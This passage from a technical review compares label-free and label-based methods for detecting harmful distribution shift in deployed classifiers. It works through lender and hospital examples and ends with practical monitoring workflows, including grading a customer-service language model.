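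All of these shifts lowered the deployed classifiers' performance, so the experiments show that the test can detect harmful shifts but are weak evidence that it ignores harmless ones. Its 5% false alarm rate applies when the old and new data have the same distribution, not when the distribution has shifted harmlessly.

The test assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. When mortgage rates rise, the new applications still look like the old ones, so the classifiers can't disagree about them any more than they do about the old ones. The test can also miss a harmful shift if the classifiers are very simple. For example, a rule that uses only missed payments can't change its answer for a new applicant without also changing it for many old borrowers. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail for some types of model.

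Training extra models takes a lot of compute if the deployed one is large. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes this problem and continues the work on disagreement, aiming to detect deterioration in performance without reacting to every change in the data. But it defines its task as detecting worse performance when the input distribution has changed, so it does not cover a change in P(Y|X) alone.

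### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Some classifiers make most of their mistakes on a few recognisable groups. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore train a second model to predict the first one's error from the inputs. They then use labelled old data to choose a threshold for the predicted error, and track how many new cases exceed it.

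Suppose the lender's second model flags 10% of old applicants, made up of 8% whom the classifier judges wrongly and 2% whom it judges correctly. Later, the second model flags 18% of new applicants. If the flagged applicants whom the classifier judges correctly still make up at most 2% of all applicants, the classifier must be wrong about at least 16%. The normal error is 10% and the tolerance is five points, so the alarm threshold is 15%, plus a margin for chance. The method adds this margin in the same way as sequential risk monitoring with labels, so its limit on false alarms holds over the whole period of use.

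That limit depends on the assumption that cases that are flagged but correctly judged don't make up a larger share of all cases than they did in the old data. Suppose the second model flags self-employed applicants, and a new group of them has steady contracts and repays as the classifier predicts. More applicants would be flagged without any rise in error, and the lender could get a false alarm. The method can also miss a harmful shift even when the assumption holds. With higher mortgage rates, for example, the second model would flag the same share of applicants as before.

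Amoukou and colleagues tested the idea on data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They left certain groups out of the training data so that the main model would do badly on them, then gradually added these groups to the new data. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but its flags were still useful. Usually fewer than 25% of the flagged cases in the new data were false positives, though this sometimes reached 40%. The flags caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. These shifts suited the method because the errors were concentrated in groups that the inputs could identify.

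### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

Some organisations can get labels whenever they want, but not for every case. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* worked for a firm that paid freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. Similarly, a hospital might be able to afford to have a radiologist check a random sample of X-rays, but not all of them.

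*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which come from another model. For each batch of data, the estimated error is

R̂ = η × S_unlabelled + (T − η × S_labelled)

Here T is the deployed model's true error on the labelled cases. S_labelled and S_unlabelled are the model's errors on the labelled and unlabelled cases, measured against the synthetic labels. η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

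Suppose a radiologist checks 50 random X-rays and finds that the hospital's network is wrong about 9 of them, or 18%. According to a second network, it is wrong about 8 of the same 50 (16%) and about 140 of another 1,000 (14%). With η = 1, the estimated error is

14% + (18% − 16%) = 16%

The second network found mistakes more often among the 50 checked X-rays than among the rest, which suggests the sample contained slightly too many hard cases. The estimate corrects for this. With η = 0.5, the estimate would be 17%, and with η = 0 it would be 18%, the result from the radiologist's labels alone.

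Bad synthetic labels don't bias the estimate. If the second network flags too many mistakes, the excess is on average the same in both groups and cancels out. The estimate becomes more precise when the synthetic labels are good. Suppose the true error is 16%, the second network flags 14% of cases as mistakes, and 12% of all cases are both flagged and actual mistakes. The standard error is then 5.2 percentage points with 50 true labels alone and 3.6 with the synthetic labels added. The hospital would need about 100 true labels to get the same precision without synthetic labels.

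The best value of η depends on how closely the synthetic mistakes match the real ones. In this example it is about 0.77, which lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. If the second network's labels were useless, the best value would be zero. The method estimates η from earlier batches only, because choosing it from the current batch could bias the result.

The alarm rule is the same as in sequential risk monitoring. The researchers prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the synthetic labels are. This guarantee, which they call "assumption-free", still requires that the measure of error have a known maximum and that the labelled cases be a random sample of current cases.

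In the experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments, much higher than the 5% used elsewhere. In the first task, a network classified small photographs while the researchers gradually added noise. Its average error passed the tolerance at step 600. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800. Adding synthetic labels from a larger network raised the alarm earlier, at about step 760. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

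A model's own predictions can even serve as synthetic labels, but the monitor then can't rely on counting mistakes, because the predictions always match the labels. The researchers therefore used the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the label, which also reflects the model's uncertainty. In the photograph task, this made the alarm come earlier, at about step 760 instead of 790.

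In the second task, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several benchmarks while another language model supplied the synthetic labels. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that a related model had failed to answer. The average error passed the tolerance at step 280, but monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm only at about step 530. The improvement from synthetic labels depended on which model supplied them.

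| Model providing the synthetic labels | Average step of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay between the error passing the tolerance and the alarm fell from about 250 steps to 170. In separate runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. The gains are smaller than one might expect from the reduction in standard error, partly because the combined estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and the method has to allow for this wider range. If the synthetic labels are poor, the extra margin can outweigh their benefit.

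The method helps much less when labels are late. A hospital can request a label today, but a lender has to wait until next year to learn whether a new borrower will repay. Its first outcomes are early defaults among the applicants it accepted, and these are not a random sample of current applicants. The researchers also describe a version for labels that arrive only every few steps. Between those steps it relies on predicted errors, so, much like the method of Amoukou and colleagues, it needs an assumption about how often these predictions are wrong.

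## What have direct comparisons of the two families found?

Few researchers have run both families of methods on the same data. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did so in 2022 and describe their comparison as the first. Their best error monitor detected sudden changes in simulated data better than every distribution test, but the simulations probably favoured it. In later studies of hospital data, the data sometimes changed while the classifier's performance held steady, and sometimes both changed together.

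### The 2022 comparison

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues generated three of their five datasets, so they knew when each change began. SEA has three numerical features. AGRAW1 and AGRAW2 imitate loan data, with six numerical and three categorical features, and differ in the rules that assign the classes. The researchers generated each of these three datasets with ten random seeds. The other two datasets are real records of electricity prices in New South Wales and of flight delays, for which they took the date of the change from earlier research.

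The comparison covered five error monitors, including DDM and ADWIN, each with five types of classifier, for 25 combinations. It also covered 16 distribution tests, drawn from three methods. The first method runs either a KS test or a rank test on the features, which gives two tests. The second, kdqTrees, divides the data into cells and compares how many old and new cases fall into each. The third, PCA-kdq, does the same after principal component analysis. Seven distance measures for each of these two cell-based methods make up the other 14 tests.

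The researchers recorded three results:

- the delay, which is the number of batches between the start of the change and its detection, divided by the number of test batches
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of batches before the change that the detector flagged
- the miss rate, which is the share of the ten seeds in which the detector never signalled after the change

The table shows some of the miss rates for sudden changes.

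| | SEA | AGRAW1 | AGRAW2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DDM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS tests | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| kdqTrees with KL divergence | 0% | 100% | 0% |

ADWIN also had no delay and no false alarms on any of the three datasets, whichever classifier it monitored. None of the 16 distribution tests detected the change in every version of all three datasets. The tests that detected it on SEA raised false alarms in 10% to 40% of the batches before the change. But DDM's failure shows that monitoring a classifier's error doesn't guarantee a good result, and the differences within each family were as large as those between the families.

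Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues blame the distribution tests' misses on the categorical features. They had converted each category into a separate column of zeros and ones, so the table was mostly zeros. They didn't test this explanation, for example by running the detectors on the numerical features alone.

Slow changes reversed part of the ranking. When a change took 10,000 or 20,000 cases to complete, the error monitors' false alarm rate rose as high as 100%, while the distribution tests' rate stayed about the same. The researchers therefore doubt that error monitors are suitable in practice, since nobody knows in advance how fast a change will happen.

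This result is odd because a change can't trigger an alarm before it starts, however slow it is. The explanation may be how MOA, the software that generated the data, simulates slow changes. It normally mixes old and new cases so that the share of new cases rises along an S-shaped curve centred on a chosen point. If the change has a width of 20,000 cases, about 12% of cases already follow the new rule 10,000 cases before the centre. If the batches treated as normal overlapped with this early part of the curve, some of the alarms counted as false were correct.

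On the electricity data, the best detector in each family made no errors. The change came on 2 May 1997, when a new rule allowed wholesale sales between states and three features that had been constant began to fluctuate. ADWIN detected it in the right week with all five classifiers, and DDM did so with three. Of the 16 distribution tests, only PCA-kdq with one of its seven distances detected it in the right week. One test detected nothing, and the other 14 flagged a change every week.

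No detector did well on the flight data, where the change was the start of the weekend. ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier did best, detecting the change on Friday but with a 50% false alarm rate. Each distribution test flagged either every day or none.

### Did the design favour error monitors?

The false alarm rates come from very few batches. In the synthetic data, only two batches came before each change, so ten seeds give 20 normal batches per dataset. Even if these batches were independent, seeing no false alarms in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. In the flight data, the normal batches were one Wednesday and one Thursday, so the 50% rate is one false alarm in two days.

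Even that alarm may have been correct in a sense. The reference sample came from a Monday and a Tuesday, and Wednesday flights may differ from flights on those days, just as card payments in Belgium differed between types of day.

The electricity data also include few normal batches. The reference period ended on 15 April, leaving only two full weeks before the week of the change. A detector that flagged weeks by coin toss would have a one-in-eight chance of flagging neither of those two weeks and then flagging the week of the change. Among 16 such detectors, two would be perfect on average, so one perfect distribution test out of 16 is no evidence that the method works.

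A more serious problem is that the simulated changes may not have affected the inputs. The usual SEA generator draws the features at random and assigns the class by checking whether the first two add up to more than a threshold. It simulates a change by moving the threshold, which leaves the distribution of the features the same. The Agrawal generator, which produced the loan data, also changes only the rule that assigns the class. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues don't say whether they changed anything else. If they didn't, the changes are pure concept shift, and a test on the inputs can't detect them.

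The distribution tests detected the change on SEA because the researchers had balanced the classes, which can shift the inputs when the labelling rule changes. Suppose the first two features run from 0 to 1, and the threshold for their sum rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Without balancing, 32% of cases have a sum below 0.80, both before and after the change. If the generator discards surplus cases until the classes are equal in size, this share is 50% before the change, because these cases make up one whole class. After the change, that class also includes sums between 0.80 and 0.95, so the share below 0.80 falls to 35%. An input test can detect this drop, which wouldn't occur without balancing.

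The experiments with unequal classes fit this explanation. When one class was twice as common as the other, kdqTrees with KL divergence missed the change on SEA in six of ten seeds, compared with none when the classes were equal. Without balancing, a threshold of 0.80 gives classes of 32% and 68%, which is close to the same ratio. The researchers may have turned balancing off, which would have removed most of the change in the inputs. This is an inference from how the generators usually work, and it doesn't explain why ADWIN also became much slower, with a delay of about 80% of the test batches.

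The synthetic results didn't carry over to the electricity data. The best detectors still found the change there, even though one class was about six times as common as the other that week. The researchers concluded that the effect of unequal classes remains unclear.

A detector can also be credited with finding a change that it isn't sensitive to. If it flags 20% of batches at random, it has an 89% chance of signalling at least once in the ten batches after a change. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector works unless its false alarm rate is also low.

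ADWIN's results show that a good error monitor can detect a sudden change in the labelling rule if labels arrive immediately, but they don't compare such a monitor with an input test when the inputs change, which is when a lender might choose between the two.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, from 2016 to 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the X-rays in a way that radiologists could see. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise 14 findings, then tracked both its AUC, averaged over the findings, and the results of a two-sample test.

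The test used MMD on a combination of compressed images and the network's outputs. Each comparison drew 500 X-rays from an earlier period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The periods normally lasted 30 days, but the researchers extended them when the hospitals took too few X-rays.

The AUC stayed fairly stable through the first wave. The p-value of the combined test fell below 0.05 after COVID-19 appeared and again after the first wave ended, both times with a delay. Because the earlier sample moved forward with the later one, a return to normal also counted as a change. The researchers didn't correct for repeated testing, so an isolated low p-value could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain signals that match the course of the pandemic.

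Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for a change in the data. That is fair, but it doesn't mean that the performance monitor failed. If the network still ranked patients as well as before, a monitor meant to detect harmful shift should not raise an alarm.

It is harder to say whether the network was still safe. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC couldn't measure how well the network handled the new disease. The labels had also been extracted from radiologists' reports by software, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can make such labels less accurate. An alarm about the images would have given a hospital good reason to check both the network's performance on COVID-19 and the accuracy of the labels.

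They then simulated changes in the patients by replacing 5% to 50% of a random sample with members of one group. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined test detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. This may be partly because younger patients were rare. Replacing 5% raises their share from 6% to about 11%, while replacing 30% raises the share of older patients only from 62% to 73%. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, though, because the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the largest group, than extra outpatients.

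The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 X-rays, it needed a 40% addition of male patients to reach significance, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%, for example. With 500 X-rays, its p-value never fell below 0.1. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000, so this test would often detect a shift too late.

The average AUC was also stable in most of these simulations. When Kore and colleagues added patients from one hospital, the measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for single findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately is therefore more sensitive, but the results were noisy, and tracking 14 series also produces more false alarms.

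Kore and colleagues point out that a performance monitor that relies on a fixed sample can be misleading when the patient population changes. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, and the model is wrong about 5% of men and 30% of women. The measured error is 7.5%. If women come to make up 90% of patients, the true error rises to 27.5%, but the monthly check will still give 7.5%. Comparing the current patients with the sample would reveal the problem.

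### Hospital records where performance fell too

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, found a closer link between the two signals. They simulated deployment using real records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Each day, their neural network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They detected shifts with an MMD test on the network's outputs, a combination they chose because it did best on artificial shifts.

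The test detected changes in age, in where patients were admitted from, and in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It also detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones, but not in the other direction. Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they detected came with a lower AUC, a lower area under the precision-recall curve, or both.

The losses varied between groups of patients. In the move from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. A hospital that looked only at AUC would have thought the model had improved for younger patients.

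These results are evidence that an output test can detect harmful shifts in realistic data. They are weaker evidence about how well it separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, because the researchers chose scenarios they expected to cause harm and focused on how detected shifts affected performance. A better check would also measure performance loss in many periods without an alarm.

In one case, the output test found no shift after two hospitals replaced their troponin assay, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one. A test on the troponin results might have found a shift, but if the network's predictions hardly changed, the new assay probably did them little harm.

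Whether a shift is detected can depend on the period examined. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift between the pandemic period and the time before it. When they used a rolling 14-day window, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The longer comparison probably diluted this brief change with data from the rest of the pandemic period.

They also updated the model whenever the test signalled a shift, and report that this raised its AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe, because AUC can't exceed 1 and the unchanged model would therefore have scored at most 0.56. The researchers report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for groups of patients in their test data. The 0.44 may be a misprint, so it shouldn't count as evidence for updating a model when a test signals a shift.

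### Models in routine use

Simulated deployments leave out many things that go wrong in a working hospital, such as late laboratory results. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after launch. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models during that time.

Kopanitsa measured AUC and the calibration slope. The slope is 1 when predicted risks have the right spread, and below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. The table gives both measures before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

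| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of hospital patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUC had hardly changed. With a calibration slope of 0.71 and no other calibration error, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 73%. If a ward acts on every predicted risk above a fixed threshold, such errors change which patients get attention, even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

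In the data, Kopanitsa looked at missing inputs, delays and the mix of patients. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods with more missing inputs. The link between calibration and patient demographics was weak, and its confidence interval included zero in every system. This suggests that a hospital could learn more from counting missing values than from testing whether its patients' ages have changed.

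The evidence is limited because monthly figures over two years give at most 24 points per system, and two series that both drift over time can be correlated without one causing the other. The main analysis adjusts for a steady time trend, but not for every other change in a hospital. Kopanitsa describes the data as routine clinical records, but kept the systems anonymous and calls the paper a conceptual and methodological contribution. The study didn't run any drift detectors, so it provides no evidence about their false alarms.

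A British trial shows how hard it is to replace a classifier's error with a measure that is easier to collect. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two commercial X-ray programs on 898 real images from one NHS trust and 564 from another. The researchers had no true diagnoses, so they tracked how often human readers accepted the programs' findings. At one site, acceptance rose over ten sessions from about 70% to about 83%, according to their model. Without true diagnoses, they couldn't tell whether the programs had earned the readers' trust or the readers had stopped checking carefully.

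Their image monitor flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%), mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other visible problems. Flagging these images may help with quality control, but the number flagged isn't evidence of a shift. The researchers had set the threshold slightly above the level that 10% of the images would exceed, so they could expect the monitor to flag a little under 10%.

### Why the studies disagree

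Which family does better depends largely on the type of shift. The lender's one-fact rule illustrates this without any difference in data or software. The table gives the number of new cases needed for 80% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming the lender knows the old rates exactly.

| | Applications needed to detect a change in missed payments | Loans with outcomes needed to detect a rise in error |
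|---|---|---|
| New broker | 110 | 970 |
| Recession | 110 | 250 |
| Mortgage rates | No number is enough | 145 |

A researcher would recommend testing applications after simulating only new brokers, but monitoring error after simulating only changes in mortgage rates. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues probably simulated something close to a change in mortgage rates. Kore and colleagues studied a large change in the images that had little effect on the network's average AUC. Subasri and colleagues looked for changes that would damage their model.

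The two groups also tested different data. Subasri and colleagues tested only the network's outputs, whereas Kore and colleagues added compressed images, which can change while the predictions stay the same. This probably helps explain why the alarms coincided with lower performance in Subasri and colleagues' study but not in Kore and colleagues'. It fits the October 2026 experiment on chest X-rays, where a test on internal numbers signalled far more often than one on outputs. However, the groups aren't fully independent, since the two papers share three researchers and a hospital group.

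The clinical studies show that one overall measure of performance can hide a problem. Kore and colleagues saw larger changes in single findings than in the average, Subasri and colleagues saw larger changes in particular groups of patients, and Kopanitsa saw calibration change before AUC. A finding that performance stayed stable therefore applies only to the measure used. A lender whose decisions depend on the predicted probability of default should monitor calibration as well as the error rate.

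None of these studies compared the two families at the same false alarm rate over a long normal period, and a lender would need that comparison to choose between them. To estimate a false alarm rate of 5% to within two percentage points, researchers need about 460 independent normal batches. Collecting that many weekly batches from one model would take almost nine years, so they would have to pool results from many models or draw repeated samples from normal data.

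## How can the two families be used together, and how should an alarm be answered?

A lender can use both checks, comparing new applications with old ones and counting its classifier's mistakes, because they give results at different times. If it receives 50 applications a day, it can compare 500 new ones with its old ones every ten days. If its loans run for a year, it won't know the full error on today's loans for a year. With both checks, the lender can respond early to a change in applicants and later find out whether the change raised the error.

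### From old loans to daily use

The lender can arrange its checks in this order:

1. Before training, it compares its old applications with the most recent ones and repairs any faults it finds in the records.
2. It chooses validation splits that resemble the way it will use the classifier. Here it trains on loans up to some date, leaves a gap of a year, and tests on later loans.
3. It freezes the classifier and writes down the expected error, the number of loans behind that estimate, the tolerance, the false alarm rates and the reference sample.
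4. From the first day of use, it tests each window of applications and stores the result with the loans from that window.
5. After six months, it compares the apparent error on the new loans with the apparent error on old loans at the same age. After a year, it compares the full error with the frozen baseline.
6. Throughout, it grants loans to a small random share of the applicants whom the classifier would refuse, so that it learns their outcomes too.

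The lender has to set the tolerance before it sees any outcomes, because afterwards it could always pick one just above the observed rise. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) similarly advise hospital laboratories to set in advance the thresholds for escalating a problem. They also recommend a silent trial, in which a model processes live cases but staff don't see its output.

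A silent trial would let the lender find missing fields and slow responses before they affect anyone. Staff would still make the decisions, so the classifier's refusals wouldn't hide any outcomes. But the trial couldn't show how staff would react to the classifier's predictions.

Some companies already keep a random sample free of the model's influence. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations. One team at a financial technology company makes predictions for part of its traffic without acting on them, so it can observe what happens without the model. Other teams understood the benefit but couldn't do the same because of regulation or the consequences of mistakes.

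Frequent retraining complicates the error check. If the lender retrained its classifier every day, it would use 365 versions before the first one-year loans matured. The engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* retrained their models at intervals from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific way of choosing the interval. A lender that retrains often should record which version made each prediction and keep a separate baseline for each version.

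### Reading the two signals together

An error alarm today concerns loans that the lender granted a year ago. The lender should therefore store the results of its data checks, so that it can compare the alarm with the check from a year ago. For any one group of loans, the results of the two checks can combine in four ways.

| Data check | Error check | Likely explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
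| No signal | No signal | No important change, or too few cases to detect one | Keep the classifier and work out what the checks could have missed |
| Signal | No signal | A harmless change, a fault in the records, or harm that outcomes don't show yet | Find the source before changing the classifier |
| No signal | Signal | A changed relation between applications and defaults, a faulty baseline, or changed labels | Check the labels and the baseline, then retrain if the relation has changed |
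| Signal | Signal | Riskier applicants, a changed economy, or a damaging fault | Limit losses, then repair or retrain depending on the cause |

Participants in four of the seven focus groups described problems with monitoring only one of the signals. A team that sees its predictions shift can't tell a serious fault from a harmless change unless it also monitors the data that feed the model, and one that monitors the data but not the results can't tell whether a shift in the data matters.

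### Neither check signals

The absence of an alarm is evidence only against changes that the checks could have detected. With 250 matured loans and a baseline error rate known to be exactly 10%, an error test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. If the test finds no rise, the lender should report that result and the smallest rise the test would probably have detected.

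The lender should then check what an overall error rate reveals least about, such as small groups of borrowers, the calibration of predicted probabilities and the random sample of applicants it would normally have refused. If these also look normal, it can keep the classifier. Because a better classifier can become possible without any rise in error, the lender can also train a new classifier on newer loans once or twice a year and compare it with the current one on loans that neither has seen.

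### Only the data check signals

The lender should first check whether the season explains the alarm by comparing the window with the same month in earlier years. Next it should look for faults in its own records. Participants in six of the seven focus groups had encountered problems with data integrity, which Leest and colleagues describe as the dominant type of failure. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data.

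A list of recent changes to programs, settings and data suppliers often narrows the search for an alarm's cause. According to one participant, the team's system recorded every configuration change, but nobody had automated matching these changes to sudden shifts in the data. The team once spent two weeks tracing a problem to a changed data-import setting. A diagram of how each feature depends on earlier tables can shorten such a search considerably.

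Comparing groups of customers also helps. A new broker should change only the applications that come through that broker. In one focus group, a team described seeing every customer group change at once, though in different ways, and taking this as an early sign of an internal fault. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied its data.

If the records are correct, the lender can check whether the classifier's predicted probabilities have also shifted and estimate the new error by weighting its old loans. If a new broker's clients look riskier, a proportionate response is to limit the number of loans through that broker until the first outcomes are known.

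Retraining at this stage can make matters worse. The lender has no outcomes for the new broker's clients, so it can't learn their default rates. If it drops three quarters of its old loans because they no longer look typical, it will only have less data to train on.

### Only the error check signals

If the error is far above the baseline from the first matured loans onwards, the lender should first suspect that the baseline was wrong, rather than that the economy has changed. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* said that a large gap between validation and live accuracy immediately after launch was a common symptom of a bug. One frequent cause was leakage, where the training data contains information that won't exist when the model makes its predictions. For example, the lender's old records might include the number of reminder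 letters sent to each borrower. This number predicts default very well, but reminders are only sent after the loan is made.

The labels may have changed as well. If the collections department starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the measured error can rise even though borrowers behave as before. The lender can test this by applying the old definition to the new loans.

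If the baseline and the labels are sound, the relation between applications and defaults has probably changed, as it did when mortgage rates rose. This is the clearest case for retraining on newer loans. Until enough of those loans have known outcomes, the lender can have staff review the applications most affected. Several of the interviewed engineers kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback. That helps if the new version is faulty, but a change in the economy may make an older model just as inaccurate.

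Retraining backfires if the lender's own actions caused the rise in error. In the earlier example, smaller instalments prevented half of the defaults among borrowers with a missed payment, which raised the one-fact rule's error to 22%. A retrained rule would predict repayment for everyone, because only 30% of those with a missed payment now default. Its error on the recent loans would be 14%. But if the lender acted on the new rule, it would stop offering smaller instalments, the prevented defaults would return, and the error would rise to 20%.

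### Both checks signal

When both checks raise an alarm, the lender should first limit its losses, for example by having staff review large loans. It can then work out how much of the rise comes from a change in the mix of applicants and how much from changed default rates.

If the error rose only because the mix changed, retraining may achieve nothing. Under the new broker, the rule based on missed payments was still the best possible rule for that feature, even though its error had risen to 19%. Instead, the lender could change its interest rates or loan limits, or look for a more informative feature. In a recession, the lender needs recent outcomes and may have to give its older loans less weight.

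A fault in the records can make retraining look successful when it isn't. Suppose a bad update marks half of the applicants with a clean record as having missed a payment. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 now appear to have missed one, and 160 of them default, as do 40 of the other 400. The one-fact rule is now wrong about 48% of applicants. A rule retrained on the faulty records would predict repayment for everyone and be wrong about only 20%. But once someone repairs the records, the original rule's error returns to 16%, while the retrained rule's stays at 20%.

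When several faults occur together, the lender has to decide which to repair first. Leest and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using simulated weeks of subscriber data, that the best choice depended on the current population. In week 9, correcting a mistake in the currency units would have helped the model most, but a test that ignored the change in subscribers suggested it would do slight harm.

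Repairs don't always improve every measure. In week 12, after out-of-date activity records were restored, a larger share of the model's predicted departures were correct, but it identified fewer of the people who left, and its F1 score fell.

Quick fixes can be hard to remove later. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, engineers described adding hand-written rules to correct a model's mistakes because retraining took too long. The rules accumulated, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. The lender should give each temporary rule an owner and an end date.

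### Too many alarms

A careful monitoring system can produce more alarms than anyone will read. If the lender tests twenty features separately at the 5% level in each of 36 windows a year, it should expect 36 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A single test per window at the same level would produce about two.

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 2% of windows contain a shift that matters, and a test detects 80% of these but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other windows. Only about a quarter of its alarms are then correct.

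The evidence on how engineers respond to alarms comes mainly from interviews. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) first reported the interviews with 18 engineers that the later paper analyses in more depth. Many of the engineers had set alerts on every feature and prediction. When there were too many false alarms, people grew tired of the alerts and silenced them, which risked missing a real fall in performance. One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that "90% of them aren't immediate". This is one person's guess about one company, and an alert that isn't urgent may still be correct.

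Experienced engineers often preferred to filter the alerts themselves rather than receive fewer, because they had learned which patterns were normal. New colleagues found filtering much harder. One team had them observe the on-call engineer until they knew the patterns.

That team's company was also working on a model to rank alerts before engineers saw them, using data on how often they had acted on earlier alerts of the same type. This should remove much of the noise, but it could also hide an alert that signals a serious fault if alerts of that type had been harmless for years. The lender could reduce this risk by showing an engineer a random sample of the hidden alerts each week.

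Combining signals is another way to rank alerts. A team in the 2025 focus groups treats a shift as important only when several signals move together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of the model's predictions. If the lender in the example above required alarms from two independent tests with the same rates, about 84% of the combined alarms would be correct, but the pair would detect only 64% of the important shifts. Real signals are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller.

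If the lender required a data signal, it would also miss the rise in mortgage rates, which didn't affect the applications. The lender should therefore use combined signals to decide what needs attention today, and still review single alarms every week. It can also merge alarms that have a common source. If one failed table changes twelve features, an engineer needs only one message, about the table.

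Whether such measures work is still largely unknown. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists repeated and false alerts among the open problems. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live use. More sources report difficulty finding the cause of a problem (31) than report poor alerts and thresholds (15).

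### Monitoring a language model

Suppose the lender also uses a language model, bought from another company, to answer customers' questions about their loans. The lender usually can't compare these questions with the model's training data, because most developers don't publish it. Instead, it can use earlier customer questions as the reference sample, such as those from a month when staff checked the answers and found them acceptable. A test against this sample detects changes since that month, but it can't show whether the questions resemble the training data.

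The lender can compare the questions by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and applying maximum mean discrepancy or a domain classifier to the embeddings. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, embeddings support only comparisons of distribution and meaning, so the lender needs another method to judge the answers.

A single error rate is hard to define for free-text answers, since an answer can be correct but rude. The lender can have staff grade a random sample of answers on separate criteria, such as whether the answer is correct, whether the lender's documents support it and whether it follows company policy. Each criterion then has its own baseline and tolerance.

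Many monitoring tools use a second language model as the grader, which is cheaper than using people but can be wrong. The lender can correct the second model's grades with human grades on a small random sample, just as a hospital can correct a second network's labels with a radiologist's.

The lender also needs to know whether the questions or the model have changed, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name. The lender can ask a fixed set of questions every week, several times each because the answers vary by chance. If the grades for the fixed questions fall, the model or the grader has changed. Regrading stored answers shows whether the grader changed. If only the grades for customers' questions fall, those questions have probably become harder.

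If a system looks up documents before it answers, the lender should grade the search and the answer separately, because a wrong answer can come from the wrong document or from a misreading of the right one. If the system can also take actions, such as changing a payment date, the lender has to check each step. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can take an unsafe action and still give a correct final answer.

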